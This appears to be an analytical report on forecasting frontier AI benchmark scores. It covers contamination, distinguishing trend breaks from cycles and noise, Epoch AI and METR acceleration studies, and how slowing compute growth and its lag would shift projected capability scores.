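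Even an accurate record wouldn't establish that lower perplexity caused the new mathematical ability. Mowshowitz asks how much of the correlation comes from everything about these models improving over time, which is the problem Yule found in series that share a trend. Pachocki says it wasn't clear in advance that these capabilities would appear at these values. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't name a benchmark or a date. The record is therefore more useful for detecting a change in pretraining than for predicting a score.

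### Training for the test

Contamination means that a model has seen test questions, or close copies, during training. If a model has memorised a share q of the questions and would get a share p of the others right, its score is

**q + (1 − q)p**

A model with a true score of 40% that has memorised a fifth of the questions scores 52%. On GPQA Diamond, those 12 points would look like a tenfold increase in compute. Leaked questions also accumulate as a benchmark ages and people discuss it online. If the memorised share in this example rose by 5 percentage points a year, the score would rise by 3 points a year with no real progress, and an analyst would estimate too steep a slope.

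Developers can raise a score without a leak by training on tasks that closely resemble the test. Some of that improvement is genuine, so the inflation is harder to separate from progress than it is with a leak. Either way, old forecasts become too low for that benchmark. If evaluators then switch to a new benchmark, forecasts based on the inflated scores will be too high.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Zhang and colleagues, however, looked for such contamination in frontier models' AIME 2025 scores and found no clear evidence that it had inflated them. The most practical check is to compare scores on public and private benchmarks. A better architecture or better post-training should raise both, whereas memorised questions raise only the public score.

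### Matching the error to the cause

Several causes produce the same forecast error, so the early sign usually has to come from a source other than the score being forecast. The table applies to a forecaster who uses final-run training compute and has not yet updated the lag or the curve.

| Change | Link affected | Direction of forecast error | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts and other efficient architectures | Level, sometimes slope | Too low | Small models reach a known loss with much less compute |
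| Shortage of new text | Slope | Too high, slowly at first | Loss falls less than the scaling law predicts |
| Better-filtered text | Level, mainly on related subjects | Too low | New models beat older ones with the same compute and architecture |
| Distillation and synthetic data | Level; also the lag, if counted from the teacher | Too low, especially for followers | Small models catch up soon after a larger one appears |
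| Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | Slope for a time, then level | Too low | Mathematics and coding scores pull ahead of knowledge scores while log-perplexity stays flat |
| Faster progress in pretraining methods | Level | Too low | Log-perplexity drops faster than compute growth can explain |
| Contamination and training for the test | Level or slope on one benchmark | Too low there, then too high on its replacement | Public scores rise faster than private ones |
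| Release pauses | Lag | Too high | Developers announce delays or hold back finished models |

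## Telling a cycle from a trend

When scores move away from a forecast, the forecaster has to decide whether the change will last. A swing that later reverses, a permanent change of slope, a one-off jump and a lucky measurement can look the same for months, yet they imply very different scores two years later. AI has so few years of comparable data that even careful tests often can't tell them apart.

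### Four changes that start the same way

In the invented example below, the best score had been rising by 14 points a year. Six months after the change, it is 7 points above that trend in every column. A steeper slope doubles growth to 28 points a year permanently. A jump adds 7 points once, and scores then grow at the old rate. A swing takes scores above the trend, then below it, then back to it. A lucky record occurs when one model scores above its true ability by chance, and no model beats it until ordinary progress catches up.

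| Months after the change | Steeper slope | One-off jump | Swing | Lucky record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +7 | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| 12 | +14 | +7 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | +21 | +7 | −7 | 0 |
| 24 | +28 | +7 | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster who mistook the lucky record for a steeper slope would overestimate the score at month 24 by 28 points. The swing and the lucky record still look alike at month 12, because a frontier series can't fall and so the best score has been flat for six months in both cases.

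Noise further delays telling a cycle from a trend. Suppose each quarterly score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The slope of a line fitted to the four quarters after a change then has a 95% interval of about ±7 points a year, so a rise in the slope from 14 to 20 points a year could easily go unnoticed. With eight quarters, the interval shrinks to about ±2.4 points a year.

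### Where swings could come from

A swing needs some cause that pulls scores back towards the trend. AI has several candidates, and they differ in what should happen next.

| Possible cause | What it looks like | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| New chip generation | Compute grows quickly while developers install the new chips, then more slowly | Scores follow one lag later, at every developer that bought the chips |
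| Building of large clusters | One developer's largest run jumps, then stays the same size | That developer's scores level off until its next cluster, while others keep rising |
| Release timing | Nothing for months, then several strong models | Scores return to the line they would have followed without the wait |
| Benchmark passing from floor to ceiling | Slow, fast, then slow again | Scores on that benchmark stay flat, while scores on harder ones keep rising |

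Only new chips and clusters could produce a repeating cycle in ability itself. But developers add them at different times, so their cycles partly cancel out in the frontier series.

MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, shows how easily a benchmark's ceiling can look like a slowdown. Lee records 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4o then added 2.3 points in 2024, and GPT-4.1 added another 1.5 in 2025. Faulty questions limit scores to about 93%. Meanwhile, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test from one of MMLU's creators, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

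### Testing for a break

The standard test for a break comes from Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after a chosen date, and checks whether the separate lines fit better than chance would explain:

**F = [(R − R₁ − R₂) / k] / [(R₁ + R₂) / (n − 2k)]**

R is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and R₁ and R₂ are the sums around the separate lines. Here n is the number of observations, and k, the number of values that define each line, is two.

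Suppose the best scores in eight successive quarters, measured in points above the first, are 0, 4, 6, 10, 15, 20, 27 and 32. If we fit a single line, the squared errors sum to 18.6. If we fit a separate line to each half, they sum to only 0.8 per half, and the slopes are about 13 and 23 points a year. The F statistic comparing the two fits is 21, well above the 5% threshold of 6.9, so a single line describes these scores poorly.

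That threshold is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores, since searching many dates turns up false breaks just as searching many lags turns up false matches. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) provides tests that account for the search. They find the dates that give the smallest errors for one break, two breaks and so on, then check whether each extra break improves the fit by more than searching alone would. They also require a minimum stretch of data between breaks, often 15% of the total. For the nine quarters since the first reasoning models, that minimum is little more than one quarter, which isn't enough to fit a line.

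A significant F also doesn't distinguish a jump from a change of slope. For that, the analyst can fit both at once:

**S(t) = a + bt + J·D(t) + g·D(t)·(t − T)**

D is 0 before the break at time T and 1 afterwards, J is the size of the jump, and g is the change in slope.

Ho and colleagues measured how often searching for a break gives a misleading result. They simulated models and benchmarks, fitted a broken line to the estimated capabilities, and counted an acceleration if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio. When the rate of progress doubled and noise was moderate, the method detected the change within two to three months. But it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations without one, and in up to 54% under some conditions. The researchers recommend using it to flag changes for closer study.

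On the real data, the method put the break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. That is a 1.95-fold acceleration, just under the paper's threshold of two. The date is odd because OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning model until September.

A jump could explain the mismatch. If the two fitted lines have to meet, the steeper line extends backwards from the jump until it reaches the older one. With these slopes, a jump of 0.14 units in September would put the meeting point in April. The data contain a larger jump than that. The best score that Ho and colleagues list rose from 1.81 in June to 2.16 in September, whereas the old slope implied a gain of only about 0.08.

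### Surprises that fade and surprises that last

Break tests assume that scores scatter around a line, but they may not. In the fixed-trend model, a surprise affects one observation and then disappears:

**S(t) = a + bt + e(t)**

In a random walk with drift, each score starts from the previous one, so every surprise lasts:

**S(t) = S(t − 1) + b + e(t)**

Suppose the trend is 14 points a year and the latest score is 7 points above it. A forecaster who assumes a fixed trend expects scores to return to the line, and so to rise only 7 points over the next year, while one who assumes a random walk expects the full 14. If quarterly surprises have a standard deviation of 2 points, the random-walk forecast's error grows to 4 points after one year and 8 after four, while the fixed-trend forecast's error stays at about 2.

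Frontier scores probably reflect both lasting and temporary changes. The effect of a better training method lasts because developers keep using it, whereas the effect of a lucky benchmark run fades. Economists have formal tests for distinguishing lasting changes from temporary ones, but these perform poorly even with several decades of annual data. A sensible rule is to treat a surprise as lasting if it appears on several benchmarks and as noise if it appears on only one.

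### How smoothing creates cycles

Slutsky (1937), in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, added up random lottery digits ten at a time and got waves that looked like an index of English business cycles. Each sum shares nine digits with the next, so high sums cluster together, as do low ones. A four-quarter average of score growth can likewise turn random variation into waves, because neighbouring averages share three of their four quarters.

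Yearly growth rates can make a single jump in scores look like a boom followed by a slump. If scores normally rise by 14 points a year and jump once by an extra 7, growth over the previous twelve months is 21 points for a year after the jump, then falls back to 14. It falls because the jump is no longer in the twelve-month window, not because progress slowed.

Removing a trend can also create a cycle. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, fitted straight lines to random walks. The residuals looked cyclical, with a typical period of about 83% of the length of the data. For scores from the start of 2023 to the end of 2026, that is 3.3 years, so detrending is the first explanation to check for a three-year AI cycle in those scores.

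Many economists separate trend from cycle with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which draws a smooth curve through the data and treats the rest as the cycle. In *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, Hamilton (2018) showed that the filter creates patterns that are not in the original series. The filter is also least reliable at the latest dates, because no later data exist to constrain the curve. Hamilton's alternative is a regression that predicts each quarter from four consecutive quarters ending two years earlier and treats the error as the cycle. It needs 17 quarters of data to have even one more observation than coefficients to estimate, and only 16 quarters have passed since the start of 2023.

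Unsmoothed data often turn up and down by chance. If growth rates are unrelated, the second of any three consecutive rates is the highest a third of the time and the lowest another third, so nine quarters of random growth would contain about five turning points. A single rise and fall can't establish a cycle, because it gives only one measurement of the cycle's length and chance often produces such movements. Moore found that leads varied widely even across twelve business-cycle turning points.

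### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The most thorough test of whether AI progress has sped up is Epoch AI's, published in April 2026. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index from WeirdML's machine-learning tasks.

| Curve | Form | Forecast beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
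| Single line | a + bt | Same pace throughout |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest | Steady, at the reasoning models' pace |
| Broken line | One line, or two if the data justify a break | Steady, at the latest pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace keeps rising, faster for larger p |
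| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Scores become infinite at time t₀ |

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI compared the curves in backtests, moving the cutoff forward one observation at a time. The first cutoffs were January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI recorded errors for forecasts up to a year ahead but chose six-month forecasts as its main test.

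Epoch AI then checked how easily the ranking changed by dropping single observations or, for daily data, a tenth of the series at a time. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal significance test.

On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, progress was clearly faster than a single line from 2023 would imply. Separating reasoning models from the rest gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its scores best. Models taking WeirdML get five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from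 before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change in the trend.

The study is good evidence that progress became faster, but it can't establish whether progress is still accelerating. Several curves with a constantly rising pace did nearly as well as the reasoning split. Suppose the pace is now 14 points a year and either stays there or rises by 4 points a year every year. The two forecasts differ by half a point after six months and 2 points after a year, both within the noise, but by 18 points after three years.

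The three accelerating measures also overlap. The ECI includes mathematics benchmarks, and all three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that other tasks may not have sped up as much. The "reasoning" label also combines several changes, since developers increased reinforcement learning, reasoning length and computing power per answer within the same few months. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in August 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a trend to and no particular reason to expect any.

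### METR's doubling times depend on the window

The measured growth rate of METR's time horizons is very different for different start dates. All rows but the last use METR's January 2026 estimates. The last row comes from Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, and uses METR's data up to 7 April.

| Start of window | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
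| 2023, older task set | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| 2023, data to April 2026 | 129 days | 7.1-fold |

A time horizon of 5 hours would reach 18 hours after a year at the slowest of these rates and 86 hours at the fastest. A single jump could produce much of what looks like steady acceleration in the first, third and fourth rows. Suppose the horizon doubled every 196 days, apart from a one-off fourfold jump halfway through a two-year window. A straight line fitted to the logarithms would give a doubling time of about 109 days. An eightfold jump would bring it down to 89. Once the window moved past the jump, the fitted doubling time would return to 196 days, and people would probably report a slowdown.

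The latest models matter most in a short window, and METR measures them least precisely. Its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, according to Globaia. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20. The doubling time was about 102 days between o1, at 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours in February 2026. Varying only the Opus estimate across its 5-to-66-hour interval gives doubling times from 64 to 147 days.

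Modelling choices also affect horizon estimates for recent models more than those for older ones. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent 50% horizons by up to a quarter and earlier ones by less. If the correction grew evenly over the two years from January 2024, it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to about 93 days. Commenters in a forum discussion of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that 50% and 80% horizons, which used to rise together, had begun to diverge. One suggested explanation was that noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates.

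METR is also selective about which models it tests, and its live tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that it may skip some releases because of limited capacity. In January 2026, one of the original study's main authors cautioned on METR's site that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, though he stood by the core results. The post-2023 figure, which barely moved between January and April, is probably the safest to extrapolate.

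### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released that model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) describes much of that year's debate as preoccupied with the idea of a slowdown.

The capability estimates that Ho and colleagues published a year later help show what had slowed.

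| Model | Release | Type | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Conventional | 1.60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Conventional | 1.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | Conventional | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Conventional | 2.09 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Reasoning | 2.16 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 2.28 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Reasoning | 2.51 |
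| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reasoning | 2.65 |

Conventional models improved by 0.25 units a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, while reasoning models improved by 0.54 units a year from o1-mini to GPT-5. At release, o1-mini was about 0.18 units above the conventional trend line, equal to about nine months of conventional progress. This rough calculation from the end points agrees with Epoch AI's finding of a jump and a steeper slope.

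Progress in the table was slowest in the year after GPT-4, when the listed models gained only 0.07 units. By November 2024, when reports of a slowdown began to appear, the best score had been rising quickly for months. Those reports were about pretraining, and a forecaster who applied them to the frontier as a whole would have underestimated progress.

A forecaster in November 2024 could have started from o1-mini's 2.16 and considered three possibilities for August 2025. If progress had stalled, the best score would still have been 2.16. If o1-mini was a one-off jump and progress then returned to the old slope of 0.352, the best score would have been 2.48. With the steeper slope of 0.689, it would have been 2.78. GPT-5 scored 2.65, which rules out a stall but falls between the other two forecasts, even though the steeper slope partly comes from the same data.

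Time horizons are just as ambiguous. Transformer compares o1, at 41 minutes, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released about eleven and a half months later, at 2 hours 53 minutes. The doubling time between them is about 168 days, almost the same as the average since 2023 on the older tasks, so these two models show no acceleration in the year after o1. Extending the comparison to Claude Opus 4.6, released another three months later, shortens the doubling time to 102 days.

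The evidence best fits a jump followed by a somewhat steeper slope, mainly in mathematics and programming, and none of it suggests a cycle. The slowdown affected pretraining and the faster progress came from reasoning training, so neither caused the other to reverse. OpenAI's pretraining gains resumed in 2026, but chance alone could produce one pause and one recovery.

### Anthropic's two slopes

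The latest evidence of a change in slope is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which covers a single company. According to Globaia, the scores of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR's 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 1.5 to 2.8. If METR chose October 2025 after looking at the scores, that interval is too narrow.

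A single bigger training run could instead have caused a one-off jump. A gain of about 9 points halfway through the year would raise the fitted slope from 15 to 29 with no change in the underlying pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could support this reading, with a step at Mythos and ordinary progress otherwise, but he argues that the unreleased models rule it out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. He is right if they lie well above a 15-point line drawn from Mythos, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

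The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, a possibility METR itself raises, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, part of the doubling would be a return to a normal pace.

Including other developers' models lowers the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. Globaia reports that METR sees two possible explanations. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, some of its rapid progress was catching up, and 1.4 is more accurate. If other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low.

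Total growth can accelerate when the leading company changes, even if no company's own growth accelerates. Todd describes this effect in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, using AI revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. A frontier series can also accelerate when a faster-improving developer takes the lead.

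METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80% of it to AI's help with research. If that is right, a forecast based on lagged compute would not have predicted the acceleration.

### Deciding between the explanations

A forecaster can work through the possibilities in this order:

1. Recalculate the whole series with one version of the measure. GPT-4's ECI was 126 in earlier data and is 122 in Globaia's current chart. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, so the gap between them grew by a sixth without any new progress.
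2. Check whether the change appears on several benchmarks, including private ones, and at more than one developer.
3. Set the break date from an outside event, such as a new training method, or use a test that allows for the search.
4. Estimate the jump and the change of slope separately, with at least four quarters of data after the break.
5. Look at compute one lag earlier. A swing caused by chips or clusters should appear there first.
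6. Write down what each explanation predicts, and the date by which the predictions differ by more than the noise.

The last step can now be applied to the ECI. Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026 and asks whether the jump is a one-off or the start of a steeper trend. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have reached about 168 by then. The swing in the table is assumed to last two years and to fall as far below the line as it rose above it.

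| Explanation of the November score | Best score, May 2027 | Best score, November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky record, then the old trend | 175 | 182 |
| Swing that reverses | 175 | 175 |
| One-off jump, then 14 points a year | 181 | 188 |
| Lasting rise to 28 points a year | 188 | 202 |

A score near 188 by May 2027 would favour a steeper slope, while a score near 181 would favour a jump. If the score is near 175, luck and a swing would both remain possible explanations until November. If AI's help with research compounds, growth should exceed even that in the last row. Globaia cites forecasts by the AI Futures Project that 2027 would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate if the current pace holds, or four to five years' worth if each gain speeds up the next. At 15 points a year, that is a gain of 30 points in the first case and 60 to 75 in the second.

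Release delays could make the May comparison misleading. Anthropic has postponed its next training run and paused some releases, so the best public score might stay near 175 even if progress inside the company continued. The next model's score would help distinguish a delay from a slowdown, because a delayed model should score about where the original line would have been on the date it finished training. Scores from unreleased models would show the difference sooner. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in November that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

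## A worked forecast when compute growth slows

While compute grows steadily, a lagged forecast matches a straight line through past scores, so tracking compute doesn't improve the forecast. The two forecasts differ when compute growth changes. The forecaster then needs to know both the lag and how much score growth falls for a given fall in compute growth. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues derived a simple relationship for METR's time horizon, in which halving compute growth also halves horizon growth.

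### From compute growth to horizon growth

The derivation starts from effective compute. If C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the training methods, the time horizon Y depends on their product:

**Y = F(AC)**

Methods improve through experiments, so a second equation relates progress in A to experimental compute, E:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ**

Here λ measures how much running more experiments speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as methods improve. Economists use the same equation for research in general.

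Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If methods are improving slowly, E^λ rises faster than A^β and progress speeds up. If they are improving quickly, A^β rises faster and progress slows down. The growth rate settles where the two rise at the same pace:

**g_A = (λ/β) g_E**

Each g is the yearly growth of a logarithm, so fivefold growth a year is ln 5, or 1.61. Suppose a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε%. Horizon growth is then ε(g_C + g_A). If final training runs and experiments keep constant shares of total R&D compute, both grow at the same rate g as the total, and

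**g_Y = ε(1 + λ/β) g**

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so the multiplier is about 0.89. If compute grows fivefold a year, horizons grow about 4.2-fold. If compute growth halves on the log scale, to about 2.2-fold a year, horizons grow about twofold.

Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model implies a constant multiplier. Whitfill and colleagues therefore forecast horizon growth without using ε or λ/β, by multiplying projected compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth.

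### The check on Llama and Qwen

Models in the same family share their methods, so A is fixed. If the multiplier is constant, the log of the horizon should rise linearly with the log of training compute, with the same slope in every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

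Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the constants left unexplained (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell a little below the line. They suggest this may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters fell as the models grew, whereas it probably stayed closer to constant in the models METR tested. When they replaced each model's compute with the amount a well-balanced run would need to reach the same loss, the R² rose to 0.949. At their estimate of ε, ten times as much compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

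This is decent evidence for the first equation over four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families. It doesn't test the second equation, because methods don't change within a family. There is some sign that the line bends downwards. A curve that allows for this fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and increases the delay a slowdown causes in reaching one-week tasks from two years to seven.

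### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. In this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems would then reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

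The harder milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown. If growth halves on a certain date, a milestone that was due one year after that date is delayed by one year, and a milestone that was due seven years after it is delayed by seven. For distant milestones, small errors in the date of the slowdown therefore matter much less than errors in how much growth slows.

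### Assumptions that 2026 has strained

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute affects horizons immediately, though they acknowledge in a footnote that delays exist. The simplest way to add a delay is to replace g(t) with g(t − L), where L is the lag. Methods would also take time to adjust. If λ is 1 and compute growth drops from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, half of the excess growth in methods disappears in about six months and 71% of it in a year. Score growth would therefore fall abruptly after the lag and then gradually.

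The assumption that compute, and not labour, limits research is harder to correct. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which hardly changes the forecast. But AI systems could supply research labour much faster than a company can hire people. On the same figures, the total supply of research labour would have to grow about eightfold a year to offset a halving of fivefold annual compute growth, a rate that would have seemed far-fetched in 2025.

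Automated AI research might offset part of a slowdown in compute growth. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 to AI's help with research. Pachocki credits automation with a smaller share of OpenAI's recent gains, but because models have suddenly begun to succeed with open problems in mathematics, he thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Neither company has published enough for outsiders to check these accounts. Automated researchers also need chips, so a compute slowdown would limit them too, and I don't expect them to offset it completely.

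The past trend also looks less steady now. METR's horizons have grown about 1.5 times as fast since 2023 as over the whole period since 2019, but compute growth didn't speed up to match. Part of the difference is probably a one-off jump from reasoning models, but a multiplier estimated on 2018–2025 data would still have given forecasts that were too low. These problems cast more doubt on the size of the result than on its direction. Slower compute growth should still slow the growth in scores, though perhaps by well under half.

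### What the spending projections imply

No slowdown is visible in spending so far. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

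OpenAI's spending projections suggest that compute growth will slow. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that, as of early 2026, the company planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. That leaves roughly $114 billion a year for 2028 to 2030. Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, a blog post quoting a news report, gives $121 billion for 2028, slightly more for 2029 and less than $100 billion for 2030 (it prints "million", apparently by mistake). A blog is a weak source, and its 2026 figure is lower than The Decoder's, but its figures for the later years fit the remaining total well. If spending is flat in 2029 and chips improve 1.35-fold per dollar, compute grows only 1.35-fold that year. On a log scale, that is less than a fifth of the fivefold rate.

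OpenAI has since raised its totals. Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reports a rise from roughly $600 billion to $750 billion through 2030, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July presentation that puts the figure at $856 billion. Stan warns that this figure may include infrastructure that the $600 billion left out. If two-thirds of the $856 billion went to training, as in the earlier plan, and spending in 2026 and 2027 didn't change, training spending would grow about 1.5-fold a year from 2028 to 2030, which is still a slowdown but a milder one than under the earlier plan.

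Signed contracts support a lower total. The research firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed deals and estimated spending of $614 billion through 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). The estimate assumes every project finishes on schedule.

The newest figures suggest that growth could slow sooner. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, while its revenue triples to $105 billion. Revenue plus cash burn roughly equals the company's total spending. The 2025 figures below come from The Decoder.

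| Year | Revenue | Cash burn | Implied spending | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13 billion | $8 billion | $21 billion | – |
| 2026 | $35 billion | $45 billion | $80 billion | 3.8-fold |
| 2027 | $105 billion | $40 billion | $145 billion | 1.8-fold |

If chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, compute would grow about fivefold in 2026 and 2.4-fold in 2027, so its growth rate would nearly halve on the log scale. This calculation counts all of OpenAI's spending, including salaries, as compute, and it leaves out whatever OpenAI's partners pay for. OpenAI has also spent more than it planned this year. In early 2026 it expected to burn $25 billion rather than $45 billion.

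Rising compute prices could deepen the slowdown. In a quickly written post, *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Dwarkesh (2026) says that spot prices have risen by more than 40% since February and that Google is reportedly renting chips from SpaceX at about twice the spot price. If each unit of compute cost 1.4 times as much in 2027, 1.8 times the spending would buy only 1.3 times as much compute. Long contracts at older prices should soften this effect, but the price rise is still a reason to doubt that computation per dollar will keep improving as it did from 2018 to 2025.

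Growth in the compute used for final training runs may slow later than growth in total compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought developers could keep scaling these runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. That period ends between September 2026 and September 2027.

### Adding the lag

The example below uses round numbers. It assumes that the best ECI score is 167 in September 2026 and has been rising by 15 points a year, and that compute growth halves in January 2027. Score growth then halves one lag later. This last step applies the result for time horizons to the ECI, which is reasonable because capability scores rise roughly linearly with the log of the time horizon.

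With a 6-month lag, scores keep rising at 15 points a year until July 2027, when they reach 179.5. They then rise 7.5 points over the next year, to 187 in July 2028. With an 18-month lag, the slowdown does not affect scores before July 2028, so they rise at 15 points a year for all 22 months and reach 194.5.

| Month | Straight line | No lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
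| January 2027 | 172 | 172 | 172 | 172 | 172 |
| July 2027 | 179.5 | 175.8 | 179.5 | 179.5 | 179.5 |
| January 2028 | 187 | 179.5 | 183.3 | 187 | 187 |
| July 2028 | 194.5 | 183.3 | 187 | 190.8 | 194.5 |
| July 2029 | 209.5 | 190.8 | 194.5 | 198.3 | 202 |

After July 2028 the 6-month and 18-month forecasts stay 7.5 points apart. One reaches 194.5 in July 2028 and the other a year later, which is exactly the difference between their lags. The gap between the straight line and both forecasts keeps growing, so over a long period the depth of the slowdown matters far more than the lag.

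A slowdown like this would also give analysts the clear bend in the compute trend that they have lacked. The two lagged forecasts are 3.8 points apart by January 2028, about twice the typical noise in a score, and 7.5 points apart by July.

### From one number to a range

Uncertainty about the lag alone gives a range from 187 to 194.5 for July 2028. Progress in methods may also slow along with compute growth. Suppose it doesn't, and efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year. At that rate, compute accounts for a little under half of past progress, so halving its growth lowers the yearly gain from 15 points to about 11.5.

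| Lag | Methods slow with compute | Methods keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 187 | 191 |
| 12 months | 191 | 193 |
| 18 months | 194.5 | 194.5 |

A structural break could push the score well outside the range in this table. The arrival of reasoning models put the best score about nine months ahead of its trend, equivalent to about 11 points if scores rise 15 points a year. A six-month delay to releases would lower the best public score in July 2028 by 4 to 7.5 points, to where it would otherwise have stood in January.

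The forecaster combines these by assigning probabilities, which here are judgements. The 12-month lag gets 50% and the other two lags get 25% each. Progress in methods is equally likely to slow or to continue. There is a 25% chance of an 11-point jump, a 15% chance of a six-month release delay and a 60% chance of neither. Measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the four sources of uncertainty are independent.

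The median forecast is about 192.5, with an 80% range from 186 to 204. Without the two kinds of break, the range would be 188 to 195.5. Including them more than doubles its width, mostly by raising the upper end. Accounting for breaks therefore matters more to this forecast than refining the lag.

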